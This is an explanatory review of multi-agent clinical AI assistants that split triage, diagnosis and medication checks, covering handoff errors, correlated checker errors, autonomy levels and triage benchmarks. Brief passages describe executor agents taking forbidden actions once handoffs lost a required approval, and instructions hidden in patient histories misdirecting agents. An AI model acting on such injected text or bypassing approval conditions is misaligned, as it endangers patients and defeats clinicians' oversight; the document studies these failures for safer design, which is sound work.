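# Clinical AI assistants that split triage, diagnosis and pharmacy among separate agents: safety and reliability

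## What a role-split clinical assistant is and why it might be safer

A role-split clinical assistant is a medical AI system that divides the work of a consultation among several agents. Each agent is a language model with its own role, instructions and sometimes tools, such as a dose calculator. One assesses how urgently the patient needs care, another works out what might be wrong, a third checks the medicines, and often one or two more review the result. The agents form a role-split team, which some writers call compartmentalised. The usual alternative is a single model that handles everything, using one long set of instructions.

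Medicine has long divided work in a similar way. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service, in *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes*, advises that where possible one professional should prescribe a medicine and a different one should dispense it. Developers of role-split teams hope to get the same protection from separate agents. But two agents, unlike a doctor and a pharmacist who trained separately, may run on the same underlying model and fail on the same patients.

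### One patient, four steps

Suppose a 74-year-old woman contacts a telemedicine service about a cough she has had for five days. She takes warfarin, a blood thinner, because an irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke.

Her first stop is triage, which sorts patients by how urgently they need care and where they should get it. In *Suspected acute respiratory infection in over 16s* (2023), England's guideline body, NICE, tells clinicians who assess such a patient remotely to consider sepsis and to treat new or increased breathlessness or confusion as a warning. They should arrange to see her in person if they suspect a serious illness, if they cannot assess her properly at a distance, or if she has another condition that the infection may worsen. A triage agent has to get the same information by asking her questions. Under-triage is rating her as less urgent than a reference judgement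 does, usually that of a panel of clinicians, and over-triage is rating her as more urgent, for example by sending her to an emergency department for a cold.

A second agent draws up the differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain her findings. Acute bronchitis is probably first, but NICE's *Terms used in the guideline* also lists pneumonia, heart failure, lung cancer, a clot in the lung and the side effects of certain blood-pressure drugs. The possibility of side effects matters for the team's design because the evidence for them is in her list of medicines, which a strict division of labour might reserve for the pharmacy agent.

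The medication agent then checks each drug and dose against the patient's other drugs, allergies, conditions and test results. If the plan includes clarithromycin, a macrolide antibiotic, and the patient takes warfarin, the agent should flag the combination. *Respiratory tract infection and risk of bleeding in oral anticoagulant users* (Ahmed, Whitaker and colleagues, 2021) describes interactions between warfarin and macrolides as a well-known cause of serious bleeding. According to *Warfarin and Antibiotics*, some antibiotics raise the INR, a blood-test measure of how slowly blood clots, while others lower it, so that the patient loses protection against clots.

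Recommending clarithromycin without precautions would be an error of commission, or a harmful recommendation. Errors of omission, where the assistant leaves out something the patient needs, are harder for a narrow agent to avoid. Ahmed and colleagues studied 1,208 people in England who took blood thinners, had bled, and had seen a general practitioner about a respiratory infection without getting immediate antibiotics. Major bleeding was 2.68 times as frequent in the two weeks after the consultation as at other times for the same people. So the woman may be more likely to bleed during those two weeks even if nobody prescribes her anything. An agent that only checks for interactions with a newly proposed drug would miss this risk.

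A handoff is the point between these steps where one agent passes its findings to another agent or to a person. An orchestrator, which may be an ordinary program or another agent, decides which agent works next and combines their outputs. Agents often pass their findings on as a structured record. Zaitseva, Ochotnicky and colleagues (2026) describe Symptio, a prototype that takes a patient's history in the waiting room, in *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis*. One agent questions the patient, and a second turns the answers into a medical record. The form that passes between them holds the main complaint, symptom details, current medicines, warning signs and confidence values. Across 100 simulated patients, the researchers counted 58 wrong or missing fields, 28 of them of medium severity and none of high severity. Even if warfarin is the only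 thing missing from the form, the medication agent will check drugs as if the patient were not taking it.

In the last step, a clinician exercises final authority, which is the power and responsibility to accept, change or reject a recommendation before it affects the patient. The assistant may also hand the case over earlier because of risk or doubt, which is called escalation. Here the clinician has good reason to see the woman in person, because NICE advises against routinely prescribing antibiotics on a remote assessment alone unless there is a sound reason and the patient knows when to seek further help.

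### The argument for compartmentalisation

*Agentic-AI Healthcare* (Shehab, 2025) describes a research prototype, built by one investigator, with separate agents for symptom checking, medication and appointments. It reports no evaluation. Shehab argues that separating responsibilities reduces the spread of errors and lets auditors examine one piece of decision logic at a time, so a failure in one agent can be found, contained and corrected without disturbing the rest. Access follows the principle of least privilege, so each party gets only the data and powers its role requires.

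The best evidence for narrow instructions comes from Mount Sinai in New York. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave language models mixed batches of small jobs: finding research abstracts, pulling fields out of discharge notes and calculating doses. Either a single agent received the whole batch, or an orchestrator sent each job to a separate worker with one tool. With five jobs, the workers averaged 90.6% accuracy and the single agent averaged 73.1%. With eighty jobs, the averages were 65.3% and 16.6%. Klang and colleagues think the workers did better because each received only the text relevant to its job.

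That is a large effect, but it applies only partly to a consultation. The jobs in a batch were unrelated, whereas the woman's cough, her heart and her warfarin are all part of one problem, and text that looks irrelevant to one role may decide the answer in another. The effect also depends on the number of jobs. GPT-4.1-mini, one of the four models, scored 96% in both arrangements at five jobs, and a single patient's visit looks more like five jobs than eighty.

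Limited access is easier to defend on principle. *KYA* (2026) describes a hypothetical hospital triage system in which the diagnosis agent may only suggest, the record-lookup agent may only read, and the medication checker cannot write to any record. If someone hides a malicious instruction in the free text of a patient's history, an agent that reads it may still give bad advice, but it cannot place an order. Shehab's prototype goes less far. Its access rules cover human roles (patient, doctor, auditor), and Shehab acknowledges that the system does not yet verify the identity of newly added agents.

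Separate roles also allow separate tests. A hospital could run a triage agent through a thousand vignettes, which are written patient cases for testing, without involving the pharmacy agent. If the triage agent does badly, its developers can replace it without changing the others, an advantage that *Polaris* (2024) claimed for a team of healthcare agents. Klang and colleagues add that auditors can log and replay every intermediate call. But good scores for each agent do not establish that the whole system performs well, because handoffs occur only when the agents run together, and a new triage agent changes what the diagnosis agent receives. A prospective study, which follows new patients under a plan fixed in advance, would settle whether the whole system performs well. Ardic (2026), reviewing clinical agents in general, found relatively few prospective studies and many technical validations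 and proofs of concept.

The remaining argument is that a second agent or person can check a conclusion before anyone uses it. Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) put this most strongly in *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*. They work for Hippocratic AI, which makes voice software for phone calls with patients, and they call a lone model "a single point of failure" however capable it is. Their product surrounds a core conversation model with more than thirty supervisor models for tasks such as spotting overdoses and deciding when to call a human. They report medication errors of 3.1% for the core model alone and 0.01% for the full system. These are the company's own figures, and the full system also adds verifiers and other components, so the drop does not isolate the effect of role-splitting.

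The woman with the cough illustrates a gap in the medication instructions that Shehab printed. The instructions limit the agent to lifestyle advice and non-prescription remedies, forbid it to name a dose, and require escalation for chest pain, shortness of breath and other listed symptoms. These precautions are sensible, but no rule requires the agent to ask what else the patient takes. The sample answer even suggests acetaminophen (paracetamol), which Ahmed and colleagues mention among the over-the-counter treatments that can raise a warfarin user's INR or risk of bleeding. The prototype as printed therefore has a medication role in which a medication review could take place, but a developer would still have to add that review to the instructions.

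### The arithmetic of chains and checkers

Some simple sums show how much a division of labour could gain or lose. The rates in them are illustrative, not measurements.

In a chain of triage, diagnosis and medication review, all three steps must succeed. If each is right 95% of the time and their failures are independent, all three succeed in about 86% of cases (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), so roughly one patient in seven is affected by an error. For the whole chain to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to be right about 98.3% of the time.

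A single model also has to get the urgency, the diagnosis and the drugs right, so this is not yet an argument against splitting. But splitting adds two handoffs, and if each preserves everything the next agent needs 98% of the time, the chain's success rate falls from 86% to about 82%. The accuracy gained by giving each agent a narrower job has to offset that loss. Raising each step from 95% to 97% would be enough, bringing the chain to about 88%.

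Real steps are not independent, since a wrong diagnosis usually makes the treatment wrong too. This overlap makes a chain of steps more reliable. Three steps that are each right 95% of the time all succeed in 85% of cases if their failures never coincide, and in 95% if they always do. But overlap makes a checker less effective, because it is more likely to fail on the same cases as the step it checks.

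Suppose a diagnosis agent is wrong in 10% of cases, and a second agent checks its work and misses 20% of the errors. If those misses are independent of the cause of the first agent's error, 2% of all patients end up with an undetected wrong diagnosis. If instead half the errors come from a weakness both agents share, and the checker always misses those, the figure rises to 6%, with 5% from the shared errors and 1% from the rest. In general, if *e* is the first agent's error rate, *s* the fraction of its errors that are shared and *m* the checker's miss rate on the rest, the rate of undetected errors is *e* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*].

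The checker will also object to some correct diagnoses. If it does so 5% of the time, it sends 5% of the 90% who had a correct diagnosis, or 4.5% of all patients, to needless review. For 1,000 patients the two cases look like this:

| Per 1,000 patients | Independent misses | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses before the check | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong diagnoses caught | 80 | 40 |
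| Wrong diagnoses that get through | 20 | 60 |
| Correct diagnoses questioned | 45 | 45 |
| Objections that are justified | 80 of 125 (64%) | 40 of 85 (47%) |

When errors overlap, more than half of the checker's objections are false alarms (bottom row), and a clinician who notices this may start to ignore the objections. A more accurate diagnosis agent increases the share of false alarms. If it errs in only 2% of cases and all the checker's misses are independent, about one objection in four is justified.

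It also matters who settles the checker's objections. Suppose the orchestrator overruled the first agent whenever the checker objected, so that each caught error became a correct diagnosis and each false alarm became a wrong one. With independent misses, 65 patients in 1,000 would end up with a wrong diagnosis, down from 100 without a checker. If half the errors were shared, the figure would be 105, slightly worse than with no checker. The checker is reliably useful only if someone competent reviews what it flags.

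Correlated errors, the mistakes that two checkers tend to make on the same cases, are therefore the main concern. A checker that caught every unshared error would still let 50 wrong diagnoses through. Keeping the imperfect checker but cutting the shared portion of errors from a half to a quarter would let 40 through. This favours making the second agent different from the first over making it better, yet it is common to run both agents on the same model with different instructions, as Symptio does. Using different models helps only so far. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often agree when both are wrong, especially the more accurate ones.

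Adding more agents can improve accuracy only up to a limit. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that if every model in a group is wrong on a share β of questions, any system that picks one of their answers, by vote or otherwise, can be right at most 1 − β of the time. When 67 models were tested on 330 mathematics problems, all of them failed on the same 17 (5.2%), more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The share may be different in medicine, but the limit follows from logic alone and would also hold for a panel of diagnosis agents. It does not apply to a team that can refer a case to a human.

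Hospitals have had the same difficulty with human checkers. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices makes the same calculation in *Independent Double Checks*: if a second person catches 95% of errors, a 10% error rate falls to 0.5%. In the studies it cites, second checks caught between 15% and 100% of errors. The lowest rate came from nurses looking for wrong-patient errors with a general checklist. It rose to 80% when the checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identifiers, which is some support for giving a checker narrow instructions. The evidence from routine practice is weaker. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* that earlier reviews found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces medication errors, partly because many second checks are not independent.

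ISMP offers two explanations that also apply to software. The first is that errors with an outside cause, such as a confusing label, tend to get past both people because both read the same label. Two agents that receive the same record with the warfarin missing have the same problem, however different their models are. The second is that one checker can influence the other. A nurse who holds up a syringe, announces the dose and asks a colleague to check it has already suggested the answer. Similarly, an agent that receives the first agent's diagnosis and reasoning may simply endorse the diagnosis. Agreement without independent checking of the evidence is false consensus, and from the outside it looks exactly like a successful cross-check.

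### Levels of authority

How much damage an undetected error does depends on what the assistant may do without a person. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat this as a design choice separate from capability: developers can make a very capable agent ask before every step. Their scale has five levels, which they name after the user's role, from operator to observer. For medical agents, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, use three, ending with a system that runs whole workflows and calls a human only for exceptions. They judge that no current system fully reaches that level. For remote care the most useful dividing line is the moment at which a clinician looks at the individual case, and that gives four levels:

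- Advice to a clinician. The assistant is advisory-only: it may recommend, but it cannot order, prescribe or discharge. For the woman with the cough, it might suggest an examination and an INR test, and the clinician would write any order.
- Action after approval. The assistant prepares the order in full, and the order takes effect once a clinician approves it.
- Action with later audit. The order takes effect at once, and a clinician reviews it afterwards, either every time or in a sample.
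- Action without case-by-case review. The assistant works inside limits that people set beforehand. They watch overall results and handle the cases it escalates.

The biggest step is from the second level to the third. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a general scheme for AI agents, accepts unapproved actions at its middle level only if someone can reverse them or if measures exist to limit the harm. A clinic can cancel an appointment, but it cannot take back a tablet that a patient on warfarin has swallowed, so a later audit does more to protect future warfarin patients than that one.

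Approval in advance is no guarantee either. Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, point out that "human in the loop" can mean anything from a quick click on an alert to a full independent assessment. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes the quick click more likely, particularly when the clinician is short of time and the output looks precise.

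A team's level of autonomy can vary by task. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* classifies each task separately, and the same approach suits a role-split team, where the appointment agent might book visits unsupervised while the medication agent only advises. Permissions can also widen over time, as in Utah's pilots with AI prescribing. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues would require more human review when the possible harm is more severe or harder to reverse. Their list of treatments that an AI system should never start, stop or substantially change on its own includes antibiotics and blood thinners, which covers most of what could go wrong with the woman's prescription.

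Triage fits badly into a scheme where agents advise and a doctor has final authority. If a patient follows advice to rest at home, no clinician reviews her case, so the doctor's authority doesn't protect her. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, places unsupervised triage in the same "red zone" as autonomous prescribing, meaning that both should be avoided without formal evidence and governance.

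## Triage agents: an emergency department prototype and larger tests

*Development of a Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Clinical Decision Support System* (Han and Choi, 2024) describes an early team of agents with separate roles, designed for emergency departments. The team drafts a triage level, a diagnosis, a medication review and a plan, and staff make the decision. The prototype is small and uses an old model, but the paper includes the prompts and full tables of results, so readers can look for the source of the team's advantage over a single agent.

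### Four roles on one model

All four agents run on Llama-3-70b, a model Meta released in 2024, and CrewAI, a software framework for multi-agent systems, coordinates them. An emergency physician agent writes the differential diagnosis and a treatment plan while a pharmacist agent reviews the patient's medicines using RxNorm, a standard vocabulary of drug names. A triage nurse agent then assigns a level on the Korean Triage and Acuity Scale, which runs from 1 (cardiac arrest, for example) to 5 (a common cold). Finally, a doctor-in-charge agent reads all of this and recommends admission, transfer or discharge.

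Hospitals triage patients first to determine who can wait, but this system does so after the diagnosis and medication review. Software is fast enough that this order adds little delay, but it makes the triage agent less independent, because the agent receives the physician agent's diagnosis before rating urgency. An overly reassuring diagnosis can therefore lead to under-triage, and agreement between the two agents may be false consensus. The prompts don't match the order either, since the physician agent's instructions refer to a triage report that does not exist yet, and the pharmacist agent's refer to a treatment plan that the physician agent is still writing.

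Han and Choi print one case with the team's answer. The patient has had a fever and dry cough for two weeks, needs four litres of oxygen a minute and is severely breathless after slight effort. The doctor-in-charge agent, whose task includes reviewing the triage level, accepts level 3 as accurate, partly because of the potential for rapid deterioration. However, the triage agent's instructions assign level 1 to patients at high risk of rapid deterioration. The doctor-in-charge agent then calls the condition critical and recommends intensive care, which does not match level 3. The case is also an odd test of triage, since the patient is already in hospital and receiving physiotherapy.

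### What 42 cases can show

Han and Choi ran the team and a single agent, both using the same model, on 43 simulated cases and compared their triage levels with those of one experienced emergency physician. The printed triage tables add up to 42 cases, and Han and Choi do not explain the missing one.

| Triage level compared with the physician's | Team | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Same level | 30 | 15 |
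| More urgent (over-triage) | 11 | 14 |
| Less urgent (under-triage) | 1 | 2 |
| A range, such as "1 or 2" | 0 | 6 |
| No level given | 0 | 5 |

The gap is probably not due to chance. With 42 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of agreement is about 56% to 83% for the team and 23% to 51% for the single agent. It is much less clear that the division into roles caused the gap, because the single agent had only the doctor-in-charge prompt. The printed prompt asks for a review of a triage level that another agent has assigned, and it omits the definitions of the five levels, which appear only in the triage nurse's instructions. In eleven of its 27 failures, the single agent gave a range or no level, which is unsurprising if the prompt never told it to choose a single level. A fairer baseline would have received every role's instructions and, ideally, as much computing as the team.

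The team never assigned level 4, so it over-triaged all seven patients the physician had rated level 4, five to level 3 and two to level 2. The single agent never assigned level 4 either, so the cause may be the model that both systems use.

The 19 patients at levels 1 and 2 matter most for safety. The team under-triaged one of them, but with so few patients the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 25%. Showing with 95% confidence that a system under-triages fewer than 1% of urgent patients would require testing it on about 300 of them, with none under-triaged.

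The physician gave each system the top mark for primary diagnosis in 41 of 43 cases and the next mark down in the other two. The three extra agents therefore brought no visible gain in diagnosis, although the scale could hardly have shown one when nearly every answer got full marks. The multi-agent system did better on whether to admit or discharge patients, with 42 fully accurate answers against 35 for the other system. One physician gave all these marks, and Han and Choi do not say whether he knew which system had produced which answer.

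### Why the two errors need separate figures

The team's accuracy was 71% (30 of 42), and 11 of its 12 errors were over-triage. Accuracy alone does not separate over-triage from under-triage, which cause different harms. Under-triage can delay care for a serious illness, while over-triage burdens emergency departments and adds to the false alarms that clinicians may start to ignore.

Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AcuityBench*, asked 12 models whether a person should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department at once. On 527 clear cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 79.3% of the time and GPT-5-mini 78.0%. Gemini under-triaged 2.5% of cases and over-triaged 18.2%, while GPT-5-mini under-triaged 16.5% and over-triaged 5.5%. A developer choosing between them for a triage agent would therefore need to compare these error rates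 as well as accuracy.

The errors also changed with the format of the answer. When the models replied in ordinary conversation instead of choosing a triage level, a separate judge model rated the urgency each reply conveyed. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.7's under-triage rose from 7.1% to 25.6%, and its over-triage fell from 7.7% to 2.5%. This is a particular concern for a role-split team, where a triage agent could pass the correct level to the next agent but give the patient a reply that conveys less urgency.

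A system that makes fewer errors overall can still be more dangerous if more of its errors are under-triage. In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared small models with the triage nurses at a children's hospital on 353 records. Working from the nurses' raw notes, MedGemma-27B-IT had a discordance (under-triage plus over-triage) of 45.6%, compared with 59.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. But MedGemma under-triaged 34.2% of the patients, while Qwen under-triaged only 6.0%.

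The under-triage rate also depends on its denominator. If 8 of 100 patients have an emergency and a tool rates all 100 as routine, it has under-triaged 8% of the patients and 100% of the emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting separate error rates for each urgency level. Its main measure is the share of emergencies that a chatbot rated as less urgent, since over-triage is impossible at the top level.

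In the same test, the chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 cases where they under-triaged an emergency. A rule that passed a case to a clinician whenever the agent reported doubt would have caught none of them.

### OccuTriage: a larger test of a team

In *OccuTriage*, Sahu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a team of agents with separate roles on 2,589 cases from Heales Medical, an English occupational health provider. The team decides whether each employee's appointment should be in person or by video, and whether a nurse or a doctor should conduct it. Under-triage here means choosing video when the employee needed to be seen in person, or a nurse when they needed a doctor. These decisions are very different from recognising a heart attack, but the test is about sixty times the size of Han and Choi's.

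Two agents handle the type of appointment, looking for communication difficulties and for a need to assess the workplace. Six others handle the choice between nurse and doctor, each looking for one thing, such as substance abuse, a mental health condition or an infectious disease. The agents go through up to five rounds and settle on a majority answer. If any agent then favours the more cautious option, the team chooses that option.

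Such a rule should reduce under-triage but increase over-triage. If six agents each raised a false alarm in 3% of cases, independently, about 17% of cases would get at least one. In the test, however, both error rates were lower than for a single agent. The figures below are percentages of all cases. All the AI results are from Asclepius, a small medical model, and the second single agent was told to reason step by step.

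| | Video or in person: under | Video or in person: over | Nurse or doctor: under | Nurse or doctor: over | Average discordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 19.8 | 27.2 | 6.8 | 32.3 | 43.1 |
| Single agent, step by step | 14.3 | 20.8 | 5.7 | 24.8 | 32.8 |
| OccuTriage | 9.8 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 14.9 | 20.2 |
| Human experts | 11.8 | 14.4 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 25.1 |

This is better evidence for a team than the emergency prototype offers. The team did more than shift towards caution, and it under-triaged about a third as often as the human experts when choosing between nurse and doctor. But the agents' roles follow Heales's own triage rules, and Sahu and colleagues do not say whether the single agent received those rules. They also did not test a single agent that had the team's reference material, step-by-step reasoning and repeated votes together. Any of these could account for part of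 the gain. In Aljohani and colleagues' study, teams of up to four triage agents, all built on one fine-tuned model, did not beat that model working alone.

The comparison with human experts is hard to interpret because Sahu and colleagues do not explain how they established the right answers. If other clinicians at Heales supplied them, the experts' 25% discordance partly measures how often the company's clinicians disagree with each other. Three of the five authors work for Heales.

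### Real patients

Han and Choi acknowledge that their cases were tidier and more complete than emergency data usually are. Tests on real patients give lower scores. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compares seven models, each working alone, with the physicians who triaged 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The best models chose the same triage level as the physicians 61.7% of the time. Their weighted kappa was about 0.47. This measure of agreement counts large disagreements more heavily, and ranges from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement.

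Even those models were given completed records, whereas a triage agent in a remote consultation has to judge urgency while the patient is still talking. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, simulated this by showing six models a conversation between nurse and patient in growing portions. At every stage, all six agreed less with the correct triage level than they did on completed records. On the same conversations, the best model reached a weighted kappa of 0.295, while three expert clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.929. The models also agreed with one another more than with the correct answer, which weakens the case for having one model check another.

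The choice of patients in a test matters as much as its format. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) evaluates two triage tools for patients on 10,030 emergency department visits, all of which ended in hospital admission. Only 43 of the patients were at the two least urgent levels. The paper acknowledges that the test therefore cannot establish whether the tools recognise people who can safely stay at home, which is the most important question for a remote service.

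*AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to remote care. The study used 2,000 messages from 1,679 patients in three US states, all on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Three physicians who had not seen the AI tools' answers judged that 165 of the messages (8.2%) described a hazard. Of three general-purpose language models instructed to err towards escalation, GPT-5.5 caught 53 of these messages, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 49 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 3.

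The same models had done far better on 41 physician-scripted cases, a set about as large as Han and Choi's. Claude caught 81.5% of the hazards in those cases, and all of them once it could consult similar labelled examples. On the real messages it caught 29.7%, and consulting examples reduced this to 21.8%. The real messages were shorter and three times as likely to contain colloquial language. Such a large drop suggests that high scores on a few dozen simulated cases are weak evidence of how well a system will handle real messages.

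Basu and colleagues also combined the language models with simpler classifiers, in 217 ensembles and 156 two-step chains. The tools in each combination classified the same message and had no separate roles. None of the combinations met the researchers' standard for triage without a physician, which was to catch 80% of the hazards while leaving 80% of the harmless messages unflagged.

The figures also give a rough measure of how correlated the models' errors were. Claude and GPT-5.5 both flagged 39 of the hazards, so at least one of them flagged 63 and both missed 102. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 79. Gemini flagged no hazards that Claude had missed.

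The tools were slightly more useful for choosing which messages clinicians should review. A simple classifier based on the words in each message sent 729 of every 1,000 messages for review and missed 12 hazards. Picking 729 messages at random would have missed about 22. Another arrangement sent clinicians every message flagged by at least two of 13 tools. Clinicians had to read 878 of every 1,000 messages, and 5 of the 122 not sent to them (4.1%) described a hazard, half the rate across all messages.

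These results may not carry over to every remote service. The patients averaged four emergency department visits a year, and each tool received only one message and could not ask questions. A triage agent that can ask about breathlessness may do better, although Srirag and colleagues' results suggest that more conversation does not automatically help.

### When clinicians disagree about the right level

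All these error rates depend on knowing the right answer. Basu and colleagues' physicians agreed well on the yes-or-no question of whether a message described a hazard (a kappa of 0.82 before they resolved their differences). Choosing among several levels of urgency is harder. Linzmayer and colleagues had five emergency physicians rate each of 667 cases, and excluded 217 from the accuracy scores because the physicians disagreed too much.

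*From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) tests Sentinel, a single agent that rates blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings from patients' homes as an emergency, urgent, worth monitoring or not an issue. Sentinel can look up the patient's record with 21 tools. Six clinicians rated 500 readings, with three clinicians rating each one. All three agreed on 42.8% of the readings and chose three different levels for 6.6%. Two clinicians rating the same reading chose the same level 59.7% of the time. When clinicians rated some of the readings again, they matched their own earlier answers 55% to 95% of the time, depending on the clinician.

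Measured against the majority vote of three clinicians, Sentinel over-triaged 22.5% of readings, under-triaged 8.1% and caught 23 of 24 emergencies. These figures exclude the 33 readings for which each clinician chose a different level, which are probably among the hardest. When Kim and colleagues used a stricter reference, the most severe level any of the clinicians had chosen, Sentinel caught 80.0% of the readings that needed a response within a day, down from 88.5%.

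To compare Sentinel with individual clinicians, the researchers judged each clinician against the other two, using only readings on which those two agreed. By this method, Sentinel caught 39 of 40 emergencies and the clinicians caught 24 of 40. However, the 40 emergencies came from at most 24 different readings, some of which were counted more than once. The clinicians worked from prepared summaries and typically spent between 7 and 28 seconds on each. Sentinel also called 12.6% of all readings emergencies, compared with about 5% by majority vote, and a rater who declares more emergencies will tend to catch more.

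Two physicians then re-examined the 17 readings that Sentinel had placed at least two levels above the majority. They matched or exceeded Sentinel's level in 11 cases and chose a level between the majority's and Sentinel's in the other 6, so Kim and colleagues counted no true over-triage among them. However, the physicians could read Sentinel's reasoning as they decided, so their check was not independent. Nobody re-examined the 38 under-triaged readings, so the review could only improve Sentinel's record. AnsibleHealth, the company that developed Sentinel, paid for the study, and the six clinicians are among its authors.

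Kim and colleagues relied on raters and did not look at what happened to the patients. Outcomes are also an imperfect reference for triage. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* points out that a patient whom a nurse rightly treats as urgent may avoid intensive care or death because the treatment came in time. Judged on outcomes alone, that patient would look over-triaged.

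## Errors passed between roles in an online consultation

Tests of triage agents score only the triage decision. In an online consultation, other agents build on that decision, often using only the information the previous agent passed on. A mistake can therefore reach the final recommendation even if every later agent works well.

### How a chain of roles fails

Some errors begin when no agent asks a necessary question. If the triage agent never asks a woman with a cough whether she is short of breath, her record will not mention breathlessness, and the diagnosis agent may take the omission to mean she is breathing normally. Diagnostic models often stop asking too soon. Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025), in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested agents that had to request examinations and tests, and used a language model to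 sort the failures. They counted 348 unsuitable hypotheses and 291 cases of premature closure (settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough evidence), but only 90 cases of inadequate investigation.

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports a case in which Kimi K2 Thinking diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia without requesting any laboratory tests, and missed acute leukaemia. The evaluator considered the sepsis treatment plan appropriate, so a medication agent that compared the treatment with the stated diagnosis would have found little to flag.

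An agent can also treat an earlier agent's guess as a fact. For example, the diagnosis agent might write "probably bronchitis", the summary might leave out "probably", and the medication agent would then plan for bronchitis. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment by Barrak on a team of a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan in the first step was the best single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

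A warning can also fail in a less obvious way, by staying in the text but no longer preventing the action it warns against. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, using office tasks such as sending a document that still needed security approval. In all 1,296 runs, a reviewer agent correctly identified the obstacle. A further step turned the review into a handoff for an executor agent, which acted without seeing the full policy. When the handoff carried the obstacle in full, the executor never took the forbidden action. Repeated compression weakened or lost the obstacle in 97.2% of runs, and the executor took the forbidden action in 31.9%. When the handoff left the approval for someone else to deal with, the executor took the forbidden action in 60.8% of runs.

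In a medical handoff, an instruction not to start clarithromycin until a clinician has arranged INR monitoring could shrink to "takes warfarin, interaction noted". A search for "warfarin" would still find the note, even though the instruction is missing. Sun and colleagues repaired their damaged handoffs by adding four items: a label meaning "stop", the condition for going ahead, the person who can give permission, and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. The executor took the forbidden action in 7.0% of runs when the researchers left out only the label, but never when they left out any one of the other items. A medication agent could pass on its most serious warnings in the same fixed form instead of in prose.

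Sun and colleagues also found that telling the executor to check its authorisation cut forbidden actions to 1.6%, although the handoffs were as damaged as before. A developer who tested only the final action would therefore miss the damaged handoffs. The medical evidence on summaries is older. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 left clinically relevant information out of summaries of 100 visits, though the average error had little potential for harm.

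Errors passed between roles matter more when a later agent cannot see the original record. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much is lost between agents in 56 small text games with hidden rules. One agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In a separate chain, eight agents played one round each and left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters, which is enough to state a game's rules. By the end, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four rounds. Giving every new agent the complete record removed the loss, so changing agents did no harm in itself. When agents still passed on only short notes but could consult the complete record while writing them, they recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest. Instructions to record evidence or keep a structured ledger made little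 difference.

Although the remedy comes from a game, a consultation system could easily copy it by writing each summary from the patient's own words, never from the previous summary. It is less clear that every agent should receive the whole conversation, because Klang and colleagues' worker agents seem to have done better with only the text relevant to their job. A short summary with the full conversation available on request may be a reasonable compromise.

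### A checklist, repeated diagnoses and a supervisor

*Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to prevent diagnoses based on too short a patient history. The system has three roles: triage nurse, senior diagnostician and safety supervisor. The diagnostician works from the conversation itself rather than a summary.

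The nurse agent asks one question at a time about the patient's symptom. It follows OLDCARTS, a standard checklist of eight items: onset, location, duration, character, aggravating and relieving factors, radiation (where the symptom spreads), timing and severity. The agent tags each question with the item it covers, and an ordinary program ticks that item off. If any item is missing when the agent signals that it is ready to hand over, the program blocks the handoff and prompts the agent to ask about it. Because the check is fixed code, it does not depend on the language model following instructions.

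A case can pass this check with important information missing. The program ticks an item once the agent has asked about it, whatever the patient answers, and after 15 turns the case moves on even if the list is incomplete. The eight items also describe only a symptom and leave out medicines, allergies and past illnesses, so all eight could be ticked for the woman with the cough before anyone learned that she takes warfarin.

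Next, five copies of the diagnostician read the conversation separately, and each lists possible diagnoses. The copies run with some randomness, so their answers should vary more when the model is uncertain. Simply counting different wordings would exaggerate the variation, since "pulmonary embolism" and "blood clot in the lung" are the same diagnosis. A small language model therefore groups two names together if each implies the other. The system then calculates the semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread across the groups:

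*H* = −(Σ *p* log₂ *p*) / log₂ *C*

Here *p* is a group's share of all the diagnosis names, and *C* is the number of groups. The result ranges from 0 to 1.

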